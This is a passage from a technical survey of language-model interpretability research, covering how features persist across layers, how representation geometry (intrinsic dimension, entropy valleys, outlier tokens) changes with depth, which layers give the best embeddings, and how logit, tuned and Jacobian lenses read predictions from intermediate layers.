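Lawson and colleagues found that most features were active at several layers over 10 million tokens, but often at only one layer for any one token. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, as content in a running sum should. Instead, a feature might be active only at layer 3 for "kettle" and only at layer 9 for "saucepan". The variance in layer number would then be zero for each token, but 9 for the two together.

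Measured this way, a single feature's variance across tokens was 54% to 88% of the total variance over all features. Its variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of its variance across tokens. In a 24-layer model where all layers contribute equally, ratios of 70% and 5% would correspond to standard deviations of 5.8 layers across tokens and 1.3 layers for a single token.

Part of this may be due to the method. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features for each vector. As later layers add longer updates, older content can drop out of the strongest 32 even if no layer removed it. The standardisation also seems to work on each vector separately, which would leave the layer means in place. Some features may therefore represent little more than the mean of one layer. The autoencoder could also have learned several near-copies of a feature for different layers. Lawson and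 colleagues looked for such copies and found few pairs of features with very similar directions, but this check would miss copies whose directions differ widely.

They also trained separate dictionaries for each layer of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and tested each one on the other layers. They left out the last layer because they expected its vectors to have a very different structure. The table gives the percentage of variance each dictionary failed to reconstruct.

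| Dictionary trained on | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 6.7 | 38.0 | 63.4 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| Layer 2 | 29.6 | 10.1 | 47.3 | 57.6 | 64.5 |
| Layer 3 | 65.3 | 42.7 | 10.2 | 43.9 | 60.9 |
| Layer 4 | 70.9 | 58.2 | 33.8 | 9.1 | 47.4 |
| Layer 5 | 86.5 | 77.8 | 57.0 | 40.4 | 13.6 |
| All layers | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

A dictionary fitted to one layer transfers badly even to the next layer, and worse to more distant ones. Yet the joint dictionary does about as well on each layer as that layer's own dictionary. Shifted means may again partly explain the poor transfer, because each dictionary includes a constant vector fitted to its own layer. One could test this directly by replacing the constant with the new layer's mean before measuring the error.

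Before training their dictionaries, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to translate every layer into the coordinates of the last one. The translation includes a constant shift as well as a matrix, but the dictionary for layer 1 still failed to reconstruct 40% of the variance at layer 2. In the joint dictionary, activity for single tokens became more spread out over layers, while the ratio across tokens fell to roughly 40%. Changing coordinates are therefore unlikely to be the main reason features are active so briefly.

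### Features that can change direction

A multi-layer autoencoder treats two layers as sharing a feature only if the feature has the same direction in both. In a crosscoder, the same feature can have a different direction at every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe how it computes one set of feature activations f from all layers together and then reconstructs each layer separately:

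f = ReLU(E₁h(1) + … + E_L h(L) + c)

reconstruction of h(l) = D_l f + b_l

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature's column in D_l is its direction at layer l, and the column's length indicates how strongly the feature is represented at that layer. Each layer has its own constant b_l, which can absorb the layer's mean, so a shift in the mean does not necessarily change a feature's direction.

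Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. For the same total number of features, it had a lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders, which implies that the layers contain much redundant information. However, it needed about twice as much computation as the autoencoders to reach the same loss. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often so gradually that they were still appreciable in most layers. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they changed considerably even where the feature remained strong. Some features kept roughly the same direction, while others changed direction rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues described the work as preliminary.

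A further experiment suggests how a feature's direction changes across layers. A crosscoder was trained on the residual stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output. Many features appeared in both, but a shared feature's two directions were only weakly related. MLPs apparently copy many features into new directions. The MLP's output is added to the stream, which still contains the old direction, so the sum points somewhere between the two.

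*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, is more confident about the method and says that crosscoders separate features that persist unchanged from those that later layers modify. But a feature's decoder direction at a given layer is only the direction that best predicts that layer's vectors when the feature is active. If a feature for kettles leads a later layer to add information about boiling, the decoder direction there will turn towards boiling even if the original kettle direction is still present.

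Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found a different problem: a feature can have a direction in nearly every layer even though the crosscoder detects it from only a few. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models, including GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and measured how many layers each feature spans in two ways. The first adds up the lengths of the feature's decoder vectors, one per layer, and divides by the largest. The second does the same with the relative change in the feature's activation when each layer is set to zero, one at a time, at the crosscoder's input. Both range from 1 to 8. In Pythia-410M, the first averaged more than 7 and the second about 2.

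They regard this as a failure to learn features that really span layers. To counter it, they tied each feature's weights across layers and randomly hid 5% of the layer inputs during training. These changes roughly doubled the second measure. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for American states and cities then scored 6.9, while a feature for digits still scored 1.0. The number of features with a recognisable meaning, as rated by another language model, rose from 405 to 3,319.

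A feature can score low on the second measure even if the model represents it at more than two layers. If a digit is equally easy to recognise at all eight layers, a crosscoder needs to read only one of them. Hiding inputs encourages it to read more, so the higher scores partly reflect the training procedure. Still, the result undermines inferring a feature's extent across layers directly from its decoder lengths.

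### Matching separately trained features

The remaining approach is to train a dictionary for each layer and pair up the features afterwards. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) did this for Gemma 2 without running any text through the model. It paired features one-to-one between consecutive layers, choosing the pairs to minimize the total squared distance between their weights. Before matching, it multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the threshold that the feature's activation must exceed. These thresholds rise with depth as the residual stream's vectors get larger, so multiplying by them puts each layer's features on the scale of that layer's vectors.

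This method compares feature directions and ignores the constant vectors, so it also avoids the problem of shifted means. Between layers 19 and 20, matched features a small distance apart had similar descriptions, while features a large distance from their match had no real counterpart. Balagansky and colleagues then had a language model compare the descriptions of matched features throughout the network. It rated almost none of the pairs in the first layers as having the same meaning, but the number rose after layer 10. The probability that matched features were active together followed a similar pattern but stayed above zero in the early layers.

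Layer 10 of this 26-layer model is at a relative depth of about 0.4, shortly before the subspaces of Llama 3.1 70B begin to overlap. However, the early-layer result is also open to doubt. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor matches mainly to their dictionaries, which differ widely in how many features are active at a time in the early layers. Early features may also have several unrelated meanings, which a short description would not capture.

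Other studies also find, as Lerner and colleagues did, that much of a dictionary carries over from one layer to the next. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) reports that early features often concern a word's form, such as its first letter, and later ones more abstract properties. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports a practical drawback of this continuity, since separate dictionaries often relearn the same features.

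Features can also be matched across layers by whether one predicts the other, rather than by whether their directions are similar. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) proposes training each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. Training starts at the last layer, where the features have to account for the model's output, and works back toward the input. Features linked this way can point in different directions and represent different properties. For example, a feature for kettles at one layer might predict a feature for boiling at the next.

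## How does the geometry change with depth, and why do middle layers often give the best embeddings?

Vectors from two layers can occupy the same subspace but be distributed differently within it. In one layer, they may spread evenly over many directions, while in the other they lie almost along a line. Studies of language models have reported both a peak and a valley in dimension at mid-depth. The middle layers of many models also give the best text embeddings, which are single vectors that a search engine or classifier can use to compare texts. Some researchers think the geometry explains this.

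### Dimension and curvature

Effective dimension depends on the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of a set of vectors along its principal directions. One version is the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For the variances (1, 1, 1, 1) it is 16/4 = 4. For (97, 1, 1, 1) it is 10,000/9,412, or about 1.06, although the vectors still vary in four directions. Another version divides each variance by the total to get shares p₁, p₂, … and computes their entropy:

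H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The exponential of H is 4 in the first case and 1.18 in the second. Small variances contribute slightly more to this measure than to the participation ratio.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of entropies that includes both versions. It applies them to the raw vectors without subtracting the mean, so the component that all tokens share also counts as a direction.

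They also discuss effective rank, which computes its shares from the square roots of the variances, and state as a theorem that it can't exceed the exponential of H. The example contradicts this. The square roots of (97, 1, 1, 1) are about (9.8, 1, 1, 1), which gives an effective rank of 2.23, while the exponential of H is 1.18. Square roots make the shares more equal, so the inequality should run the other way. Numbers from papers using different versions are therefore not comparable, even if they are all called effective dimension or rank.

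Intrinsic dimension requires only distances. For each vector, the TwoNN estimator takes the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. If the vectors are spread evenly in a small region of d dimensions, the proportion of them with a ratio r₂/r₁ above m is m to the power −d. The most likely d for N vectors is then

d = N / (sum of log(r₂/r₁) over all vectors)

In two dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first. In ten dimensions it is only 7% farther, because volume grows so fast with distance that a slightly larger radius is enough to include another point.

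The intrinsic dimension can be lower or higher than the effective dimension. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but an effective dimension of 2. The cigar-shaped cloud with variances (97, 1, 1, 1) has an effective dimension of about 1 but an intrinsic dimension of 4, provided it has enough points that neighbours are closer together than the cigar is thick.

Skean and colleagues measure curvature along the path from token to token within one layer. They subtract each token's vector from the next one's and average the angles between successive differences. A text whose vectors lie in order on a straight line has a curvature of 0 degrees. Mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length give 120 degrees, because each vector is added in one difference and subtracted in the next. This path is different from the path of a single token through the layers, which Aubry and colleagues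 measured with their line-shape score.

### The peak in intrinsic dimension

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) measures intrinsic dimension in two families of non-text transformers. ESM-2 models learn to fill in missing amino acids in proteins, and Image GPT models learn to predict the next colour in an image. For each protein or image, the paper averages the vectors over all positions, then applies TwoNN to the averages.

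In ESM-2, intrinsic dimension rose quickly to about 20 in the smallest model and 32 in the largest. After roughly the first third of the layers, it fell to between 5 and 7 in every model, stayed there for more than half the network, and rose again at the end towards its value at the input. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the final rise to the training task, which requires the model to reconstruct parts of its input. In Image GPT, intrinsic dimension fell much less, from peaks of 25 to 32 down to about 22 at a relative depth of 0.3 to 0.4. The two larger models then had a second, shallower peak.

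Neighbours changed most around the first peak. In the first 40% of ESM-2's layers, only about half of a protein's nearest neighbours stayed the same from one layer to the next. In the flat stretch of the larger models, more than 90% did. Valeriani and colleagues found that the vectors best reflected abstract properties, such as distant evolutionary relationships between proteins, after the first peak, where intrinsic dimension was low.

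Intrinsic dimension also peaks in language models. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, 2024) studied five models from 2022 to 2024 with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT-6.7B. They took 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection, and kept only the vector at the last position of each. To estimate intrinsic dimension, they compared each vector's distance to its 2k-th nearest neighbour with its distance to its k-th, which is the TwoNN method when k = 1. They varied k and picked a value around which the estimate was stable, because noise distorts estimates from very small neighbourhoods and curvature of the surface distorts those from large ones.

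The vectors have 4,096 entries, but their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four of the five models, intrinsic dimension began to rise steeply at about layer 6 or 7 of 32 and had mostly come down by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five had a second peak near the end, which was lower than the first except in OLMo. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the text, intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer, so the peak depends on the input being coherent language.

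To find out what changes at the peak, they took each passage's nearest neighbour at one layer and checked how it ranked among the passage's neighbours at another. They scaled the average rank so that 0 means nearest neighbours at the one layer are still nearest at the other, and 1 means the two layers' neighbours are unrelated. Passages that were neighbours at the peak were generally far apart in the model's first layer. Yet neighbours at one model's peak predicted those at another's well, though the models had been trained separately. Probes for grammar and meaning reached or approached their best accuracy within the peak.

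Models that predicted text better tended to have an earlier peak (the rank correlation between prediction error and the layer where the peak starts was 0.65). The correlation between prediction error and the height of the peak was weaker and not statistically significant. Both correlations come from 15 combinations of model and text collection, but these include only five models, one of which peaks much later than the others.

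Cheng and colleagues locate the first abstract processing at the peak in dimensionality, while Valeriani and colleagues find abstract information in the low-dimensional layers after it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from the methods, since the earlier study averaged over positions and judged each layer by its nearest neighbours, whereas they used the last position and trained probes. This could well matter, because a probe needs only one direction that separates the classes and can ignore the rest. Nearest neighbours belong to the same class only if the difference between classes outweighs everything else that affects the distances, which is easier once variation along the other directions has shrunk.

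### The valley in entropy

Skean and colleagues computed the entropy H over the tokens of a single text, which they call prompt entropy. In Pythia-410M, it dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. Larger Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters, had a deeper dip. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT, where every position can use information from both sides, and varied little in Mamba, which has no attention. An image model trained to predict the next patch also had a dip, but four other vision transformers did not. Skean and colleagues concluded that predicting a sequence from left to right leads a model to compress information in its middle layers.

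Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace the valley to a single token. In many models, the vector at the first position grows to hundreds or thousands of times the length of the others within a few layers. The first position of GPT2-XL, with its steep early growth, is an older example of such an outlier token. Let M be its squared length, R the sum of the squared lengths of all other tokens' vectors, and α the average squared cosine between those vectors and the outlier, with longer vectors counting for more. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

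share of the largest direction ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

For example, if 100 ordinary tokens have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to an outlier of length 10, then M = R = 100 and the outlier's direction accounts for at least half of the total squared length. If the outlier's length is 100, the share is at least 99%, and at length 1,000 it is at least 99.99%. Entropy must then be close to zero, however the other vectors are arranged. The effect is weaker in longer texts. With 1,000 ordinary tokens, an outlier of length 10 guarantees a share of only 9%.

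The timing fits this account. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 school maths problems. The outlier typically appeared by layer 5, and entropy collapsed at the same layer. Layer-to-layer changes in the outlier's norm and in entropy had a correlation of −0.9. In Pythia-410M, the jump came at layer 5 regardless of the text. Towards the end of the network, the ordinary tokens' vectors get much longer, the ratio of the outlier's norm to theirs falls from over 1,000 to under 10, and entropy recovers.

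At the layer where the outlier appears, many attention heads also start to put most of their weight on the first position. This is called an attention sink. A head's weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still put its weight somewhere. Putting it on the first position has little effect because what the head copies from there is close to zero. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as a sink if it gives the first position at least 30% of its attention on average, and nearly all heads in the middle layers met that threshold.

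They then removed the outlier in Llama 3 8B by setting to zero only what the first layer's MLP adds at the first position. The vector there stayed at most twice as long as the others, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. (They describe the entropy scale both as bits and as normalised entropy, but in either case 0.02 means that the vectors lie almost entirely along one direction.) The proportion of heads with a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the outlier grows in several steps. Preventing one step weakened the compression, and preventing all of them eliminated it.

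Outliers are less tightly linked to sinks than to entropy, where the link is mathematical. In some models, sinks persisted after the compression had gone. OpenAI's gpt-oss models give each attention head a built-in way to withhold attention, which should reduce the need for a sink, but they still develop the outlier and the compression valley. In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance arises differently, because all the vectors start out long and the model shortens the ordinary ones.

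Skean and colleagues measured entropy at several points within each layer and found that it dropped steeply in the residual stream, while the outputs of attention and the MLP showed only mild compression. They regard this as evidence of filtering, but the outlier also offers a simpler explanation, since we would expect the same pattern if one layer writes a huge vector at the first position and the residual stream carries it along.

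### How a peak and a valley can coexist

A single outlier token can produce the example variances (97, 1, 1, 1). Suppose 100 ordinary tokens have a variance of 1 in each of four directions, so a typical vector has length 2. Adding one outlier of length 98 along the first direction raises the average squared length in that direction to 97 times that in the others, and lowers the participation ratio from 4 to 1.06. Subtracting the mean barely changes this, because the mean contains only about a hundredth of the outlier.

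The outlier barely affects the estimate of intrinsic dimension, because it is too far away to be any other token's first or second nearest neighbour. Its own ratio of second- to first-neighbour distance is close to 1, since all other tokens are about equally far from it, and this can raise the estimate by at most 1%. Intrinsic dimension can therefore rise among the ordinary tokens at the same layers where entropy over all tokens collapses.

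The studies also measured different sets of vectors:

| Study | Vectors compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | One average per protein or image | Intrinsic dimension | Early peak, then a fall |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of each passage | Intrinsic dimension | Peak, mostly between layers 7 and 20 of 32 |
| Skean and colleagues | All tokens of one text | Entropy | Mid-depth valley in Pythia |
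| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | All tokens of one text | Entropy | Mid-depth valley in most models tested |

Cheng and colleagues deliberately excluded the first position, so their peak reflects how different passages are arranged relative to each other. The valley reflects the tokens within one passage, including the outlier. The two results are compatible, and neither shows that ordinary tokens become more alike at mid-depth. A phase-diagram study of pretraining, discussed in a later section, excludes outlier tokens and finds little change in effective dimension.

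Outliers complicate other measures that use all tokens. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, the method adds the distances within the two pairs. It then takes half the difference between the two largest sums, which is zero for any tree, and divides it by the largest distance in the set. Across ten models, the paper reports values near 1 in the middle layers and much lower values at the end, for example between 0.55 and 0.68 in Qwen2.5-7B. It concludes that distances become more tree-like in the last layers.

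However, by the triangle inequality, the stated formula cannot give values above 0.5, so these values must come from some other calculation. An outlier would also determine the largest distance in the middle layers. The drop at the end may be real, but it occurs where outliers shrink relative to other tokens, and its size is hard to interpret. Comparing models at the same layer is perhaps safer. On programming tasks, the final-layer value was lower in a code-specialised version of Qwen2.5 than in the general one, and in tests on generated code this difference remained after centring.

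### Middle layers as text embeddings

Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several models on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection for comparing text embeddings. The tasks covered classification (ten), sentence similarity (nine), clustering (six), re-ranking search results (four), and detecting duplicates or paraphrases (three). The models included Pythia, Llama 3, the older BERT, and the attention-free Mamba. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

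This comparison slightly favours the intermediate layers because it picks the best of twenty or more, and one of them could beat the last layer by luck. Luck alone is unlikely to produce a 16% gain, though. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran the same 32 tasks on larger decoder-only models and also found that middle layers did best, with those at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.75 beating early and late layers by 10% to 20%. Linear probes trained on science exam questions also did best in that range.

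One explanation for why middle layers often give better embeddings is the training objective. After the last layer, the vector only has to give the right scores for the next token. "She filled the kettle with" and "The bath was full of" are both likely to continue with "water", so a model can give them similar final vectors although they are about different things. Two texts about kettles can have very different final vectors if they continue differently. An embedding should instead group texts by what they are about, and the vectors in middle layers are less specialized for predicting the next word.

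The vision models that Skean and colleagues tested fit this explanation. The one trained to predict the next patch was most accurate at intermediate layers. Accuracy increased up to the last layers in four others, which were trained to predict labels, reconstruct hidden patches or match altered views of an image.

A second explanation is that compression improves the embeddings by discarding irrelevant detail and leaving the meaning in a few directions. Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers balance keeping information with removing noise, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that embedding tasks benefit from the low-dimensional phase. In support, Skean and colleagues correlated seven measures with task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. These were prompt entropy, the entropy of average vectors across texts, effective rank, curvature, and three measures of how little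 a layer's vectors change when typing errors or split words are added to the text. All seven correlated strongly with performance, especially curvature and two of the last three.

However, any two curves that bend at mid-depth will correlate, and the layers of one model are not independent observations. BERT and Mamba are more informative because their middle layers also gave better embeddings than their last layers, even though BERT's entropy stayed high and Mamba's changed little. The entropy valley is evidently not necessary for middle layers to give better embeddings.

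Where a valley exists, most of it comes from the outlier, a long vector at the first position that doesn't remove detail from the other vectors. A direct test would be to suppress the outlier and see whether the middle layers still give the best embeddings. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) offers some evidence from Evo, a model of DNA sequences. The paper recommends layer 10, just before the first token's vector grows and the vectors compress at layer 11, although numerical stability is part of the reason for that choice.

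Fine-tuning doesn't consistently lower prompt entropy either. Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with two versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to produce embeddings. Both handled typing errors better than the original. The version trained without labels had higher prompt entropy than the original, while the version with additional supervised training had lower prompt entropy.

How much performance drops in the last layers also depends on how the embeddings are used. Cheng and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy levelled off at the peak in intrinsic dimension and stayed high through the later layers. A trained classifier can give no weight to directions that only concern the next word, but those directions interfere with clustering and similarity tasks, which compare distances or angles directly. This can't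 fully explain the drop, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also used trained probes, and the probes' accuracy fell in the late layers.

### When the pattern appears in training

Skean and colleagues also followed Pythia-410M from training step 1 to step 143,000. The middle layers changed most: their prompt entropy fell steadily and the path from token to token became straighter. The earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. The researchers take this to mean that early layers soon settle on a basic representation of the tokens, and that most later improvement happens in the middle layers.

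Outliers explain at least part of the fall in entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined Pythia models of three sizes at nine checkpoints, though with only one prompt. The outlier, the entropy valley and the attention sinks were all absent at step 1. All three were present by about step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and remained from then on.

In Pythia 6.9B, by contrast, intrinsic dimension rose at all layers during training, and the peak became more pronounced. A model can therefore look more compressed or more expanded as it learns, depending on the measure.

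Valeriani and colleagues saw two stages in the training of a protein model with 650 million parameters. The early peak formed within the first 10,000 steps, while the rest of the curve still resembled that of an untrained model. The low-dimensional stretch in the layers after the peak developed mainly between steps 10,000 and 30,000. The image model also formed its peak first and its minimum later. None of these results shows migration, because we can't tell which properties a layer's directions represent from a change in how many there are.

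### Choosing a layer without labels

With labelled examples, it is easy to score the embeddings from every layer on a validation set and use the best layer. Without labels, a measure of geometry would be useful for choosing one. Valeriani and colleagues proposed using the layer where intrinsic dimension reaches its minimum after the first peak, and found that this picked good layers for protein searches and image classification. The rule may not carry over to language models, where Cheng and colleagues found that classifiers already worked well at the peak itself.

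Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, followed the texts of 30 MTEB tasks through 31 models. Of these, 25 had been trained to produce embeddings and six were ordinary language models. They compared layers in three ways:

- how far the main subspace turns between two layers, as the square root of the sum of its squared principal angles
- how many of a text's nearest neighbours at one layer are still its neighbours at the next
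- how closely the clusters of texts at a layer match those at the last layer

Each measure, reduced to one number per model, helped predict which embedding models would score well. The best predictor was the sum of the angles between the input and last-layer subspaces, which had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with benchmark scores and was significant in 28 of the 30 tasks. The average correlation was 0.58 for late stability of neighbours and 0.52 for agreement with the final clusters. Part of the 0.64 correlation may come from how the sum is calculated. It includes one angle for each direction needed to cover 95% of the variance at the last layer, so a model whose final vectors spread over more directions can get a higher score even if its subspace turns no further.

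Choosing a layer is a different problem from choosing a model, and Jiang and colleagues did not test whether their measures can pick the best layer for embeddings. The measures are not suited to that task as they stand. The third measure is by definition highest at the last layer, so maximising it would always select that layer. A neighbourhood can be stable without being good, and the total turn from input to output does not score the layers in between.

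Their experiment on skipping layers also suggests that a measure that works for comparing models may not work for choosing layers. Late stability of neighbours was a fairly good guide to a model's quality. But when they skipped 20% of the eligible layers, choosing those with the most stable neighbourhoods lowered task scores by 15.5% on average, compared with 12.1% for layers chosen at random. Skipping layers whose clusters already matched the final ones lowered scores by only 6.1%.

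### When to use the last layer

Most dedicated embedding models are language models trained further to pull the vectors of related texts together and push those of unrelated texts apart. This training acts on the model's output vector, which is usually the last layer's vector at one position or averaged over positions. The last layer is then optimised for comparing texts, so it no longer specialises in predicting the next token. Jiang and colleagues accordingly use the final layer as the reference for all 25 of their embedding models. An earlier layer could still be better for a task very unlike the training data, but the results from Pythia and Llama 3 are no reason to expect this.

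The last layer is also the natural choice for tasks close to next-token prediction. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to each layer, predictions kept improving up to the end of the network, often most sharply in the last 15% of layers.

For a general language model without further training, a layer between a quarter and three quarters of the way up is a reasonable first guess. Anyone who averages the vectors at that layer should consider leaving out the first position. If its vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, it adds a component of length 20 to the average for a 50-token text and 10 for a 100-token text. The distance between the two texts' embeddings would then mostly reflect their difference in length.

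## At what depth does the model's prediction appear?

Researchers can apply a model's final steps to earlier layer embeddings, as in the worked example at the start. The resulting scores depend on the choice of lens as well as on the embedding, and two lenses can give opposite results at the same layer. So if the scores already favour the right word after layer 20, that alone doesn't show that the model's prediction is fixed by then.

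### Three lenses

The simplest is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. With U for the unembedding matrix, it is

logit lens = softmax(U · Norm(h(l)))

The logit lens gives the probabilities that the model would output if all layers after layer l added nothing. It assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every depth, which works reasonably well for GPT-2. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) reports that the correct next token appears roughly in GPT-2's middle layers, and that later layers raise its probability.

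The logit lens works badly in other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even with a version of the lens that keeps the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the most recent input token.

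The logit lens also favours some tokens systematically. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts, once for the final layer (p) and once for the lens (q), and computed the KL divergence between the two averages:

KL = sum over all tokens of p · log₂(p/q)

This measure is zero if the lens's average prediction matches the model's. It was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. A lens would reach 4 bits if it gave every token that the model predicts one sixteenth of the model's average probability and put the rest on tokens that the model never predicts. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

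Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed the tuned lens, which translates each layer embedding before unembedding it:

tuned lens = softmax(U · Norm(A h(l) + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A and constant vector b. Researchers train them to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones at each position, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The tuned lens allows each layer its own coordinates, but assumes that one map per layer can translate them for all tokens. In Pythia 12B, a map trained for one layer usually performed modestly worse on neighbouring layers, which fits the gradual rotation that Xu and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better.

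The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct word, so training doesn't reward the lens for predicting better than the model does. But training can still put information into the lens that the layer embedding lacks.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens. Its matrix comes from the model's derivatives:

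J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

Jacobian lens = softmax(U · Norm(J(l) h(l)))

The derivative describes how a small change to the layer embedding at position t would change the final vector at position t′, which is the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. Like the tuned lens, this lens allows coordinates to change with depth, but it assumes that one average linear map can approximate all the remaining layers. A word scores high if the vector tends to make the model produce it now or later, so a high-scoring word need not be a prediction of the next token.

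The two-layer example from the start shows how the lenses differ. After layer 1 the vector is (1, 1, 0), and the logit lens gives "blick" and "dax" equal scores. Suppose that layer 2 always adds the same vector, (0, 1, 1), to every token's vector. The tuned lens can then learn b = (0, 1, 1) and put "dax" ahead, as the final layer does. The Jacobian lens leaves the two words tied, because adding a constant doesn't change the derivative, so J is the identity matrix. The tuned lens predicts the output better here, but it puts "dax" ahead only because b includes what layer 2 hasn't added yet.

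Gurnee and colleagues similarly found in practice that when a model works through an unwritten intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step. They found even the logit lens more useful in such cases. The logit lens agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last several layers and shows much of the same structure in earlier layers, though less reliably.

### Common words come first

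In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and, after each layer, recorded the top prediction for the next token. They also ranked the tokens in each model's vocabulary by how often they occur in Wikipedia, where the ten most common make up about a quarter of the text.

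After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of top guesses were among these ten tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early guesses differed from the final prediction. Tokens outside the thousand most common made up about 10% of early guesses, and nearly all of those guesses had changed by the final layer. The other three models showed a similar pattern. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine", in which early layers predict words that are likely in any text and later layers replace them with words that fit the context.

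However, a tuned lens would produce common words even from a layer embedding that contained nothing useful. It would minimize the expected KL divergence by ignoring the embedding and using the constant b to reproduce the average of the model's final distributions. Its top guess would then always be the token with the highest average probability, and that guess would come from the lens rather than the layer.

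The logit lens gives the opposite result in early layers, where its top-ranked tokens are mostly rare. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing there, and suggest that rare tokens dominate simply because there are tens of thousands of them. In the first of two checks on the tuned lens, they compared the average probability it gave each token with the final layer's average, and found a close match at all depths. But this check is inconclusive, because training pushes the lens towards this match whether or not the layer is informative.

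In the other, better check, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens while reducing the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top guess in early layers. This is evidence against the lens simply favouring whatever dominates its loss. It is not conclusive, because the lens alters a single vector that determines all the scores, so training on other common words may also raise the score of "the". They also argue that a bias of the lens should appear at every depth. That would be true of a constant preference, but a lens that relies on word frequency when it has little other information would do so mainly in early layers.

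The first layer seems to contain some information about what comes next. Roughly 20% of its common-word guesses matched the model's final prediction, and "the" makes up only 4–5% of the text, so a lens that always guessed "the" would presumably do worse. This is unsurprising, as Elhage and colleagues had shown that a model with no layers can learn which token tends to follow which. The safest interpretation is that the first layer supports predictions from the current token and little else. Saying that the model "proposes" a common word there is only one way to describe the result, because later layers need not use that word as a proposal.

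### From answer options to an answer

Gupta and colleagues gave the models four solved examples followed by a new question. The questions came from MMLU (a collection of exam questions with options A to D), a sentiment task with the options "positive" and "negative", and two other tasks. According to the tuned lens, the valid options rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the network, but their order kept changing after that. In Pythia-6.9B, the middle layers tended to favour A on the exam questions. On the sentiment task, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer.

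For the patching test, the researchers ran the model on a sentiment question, recorded the vector at the position where the model gives its answer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was working on an exam question. When they did this at layers up to a certain depth, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D, evidently because later layers could still bring in the letters from the rest of the prompt. Beyond that depth, the inserted vector determined the type of answer, and the model answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative".

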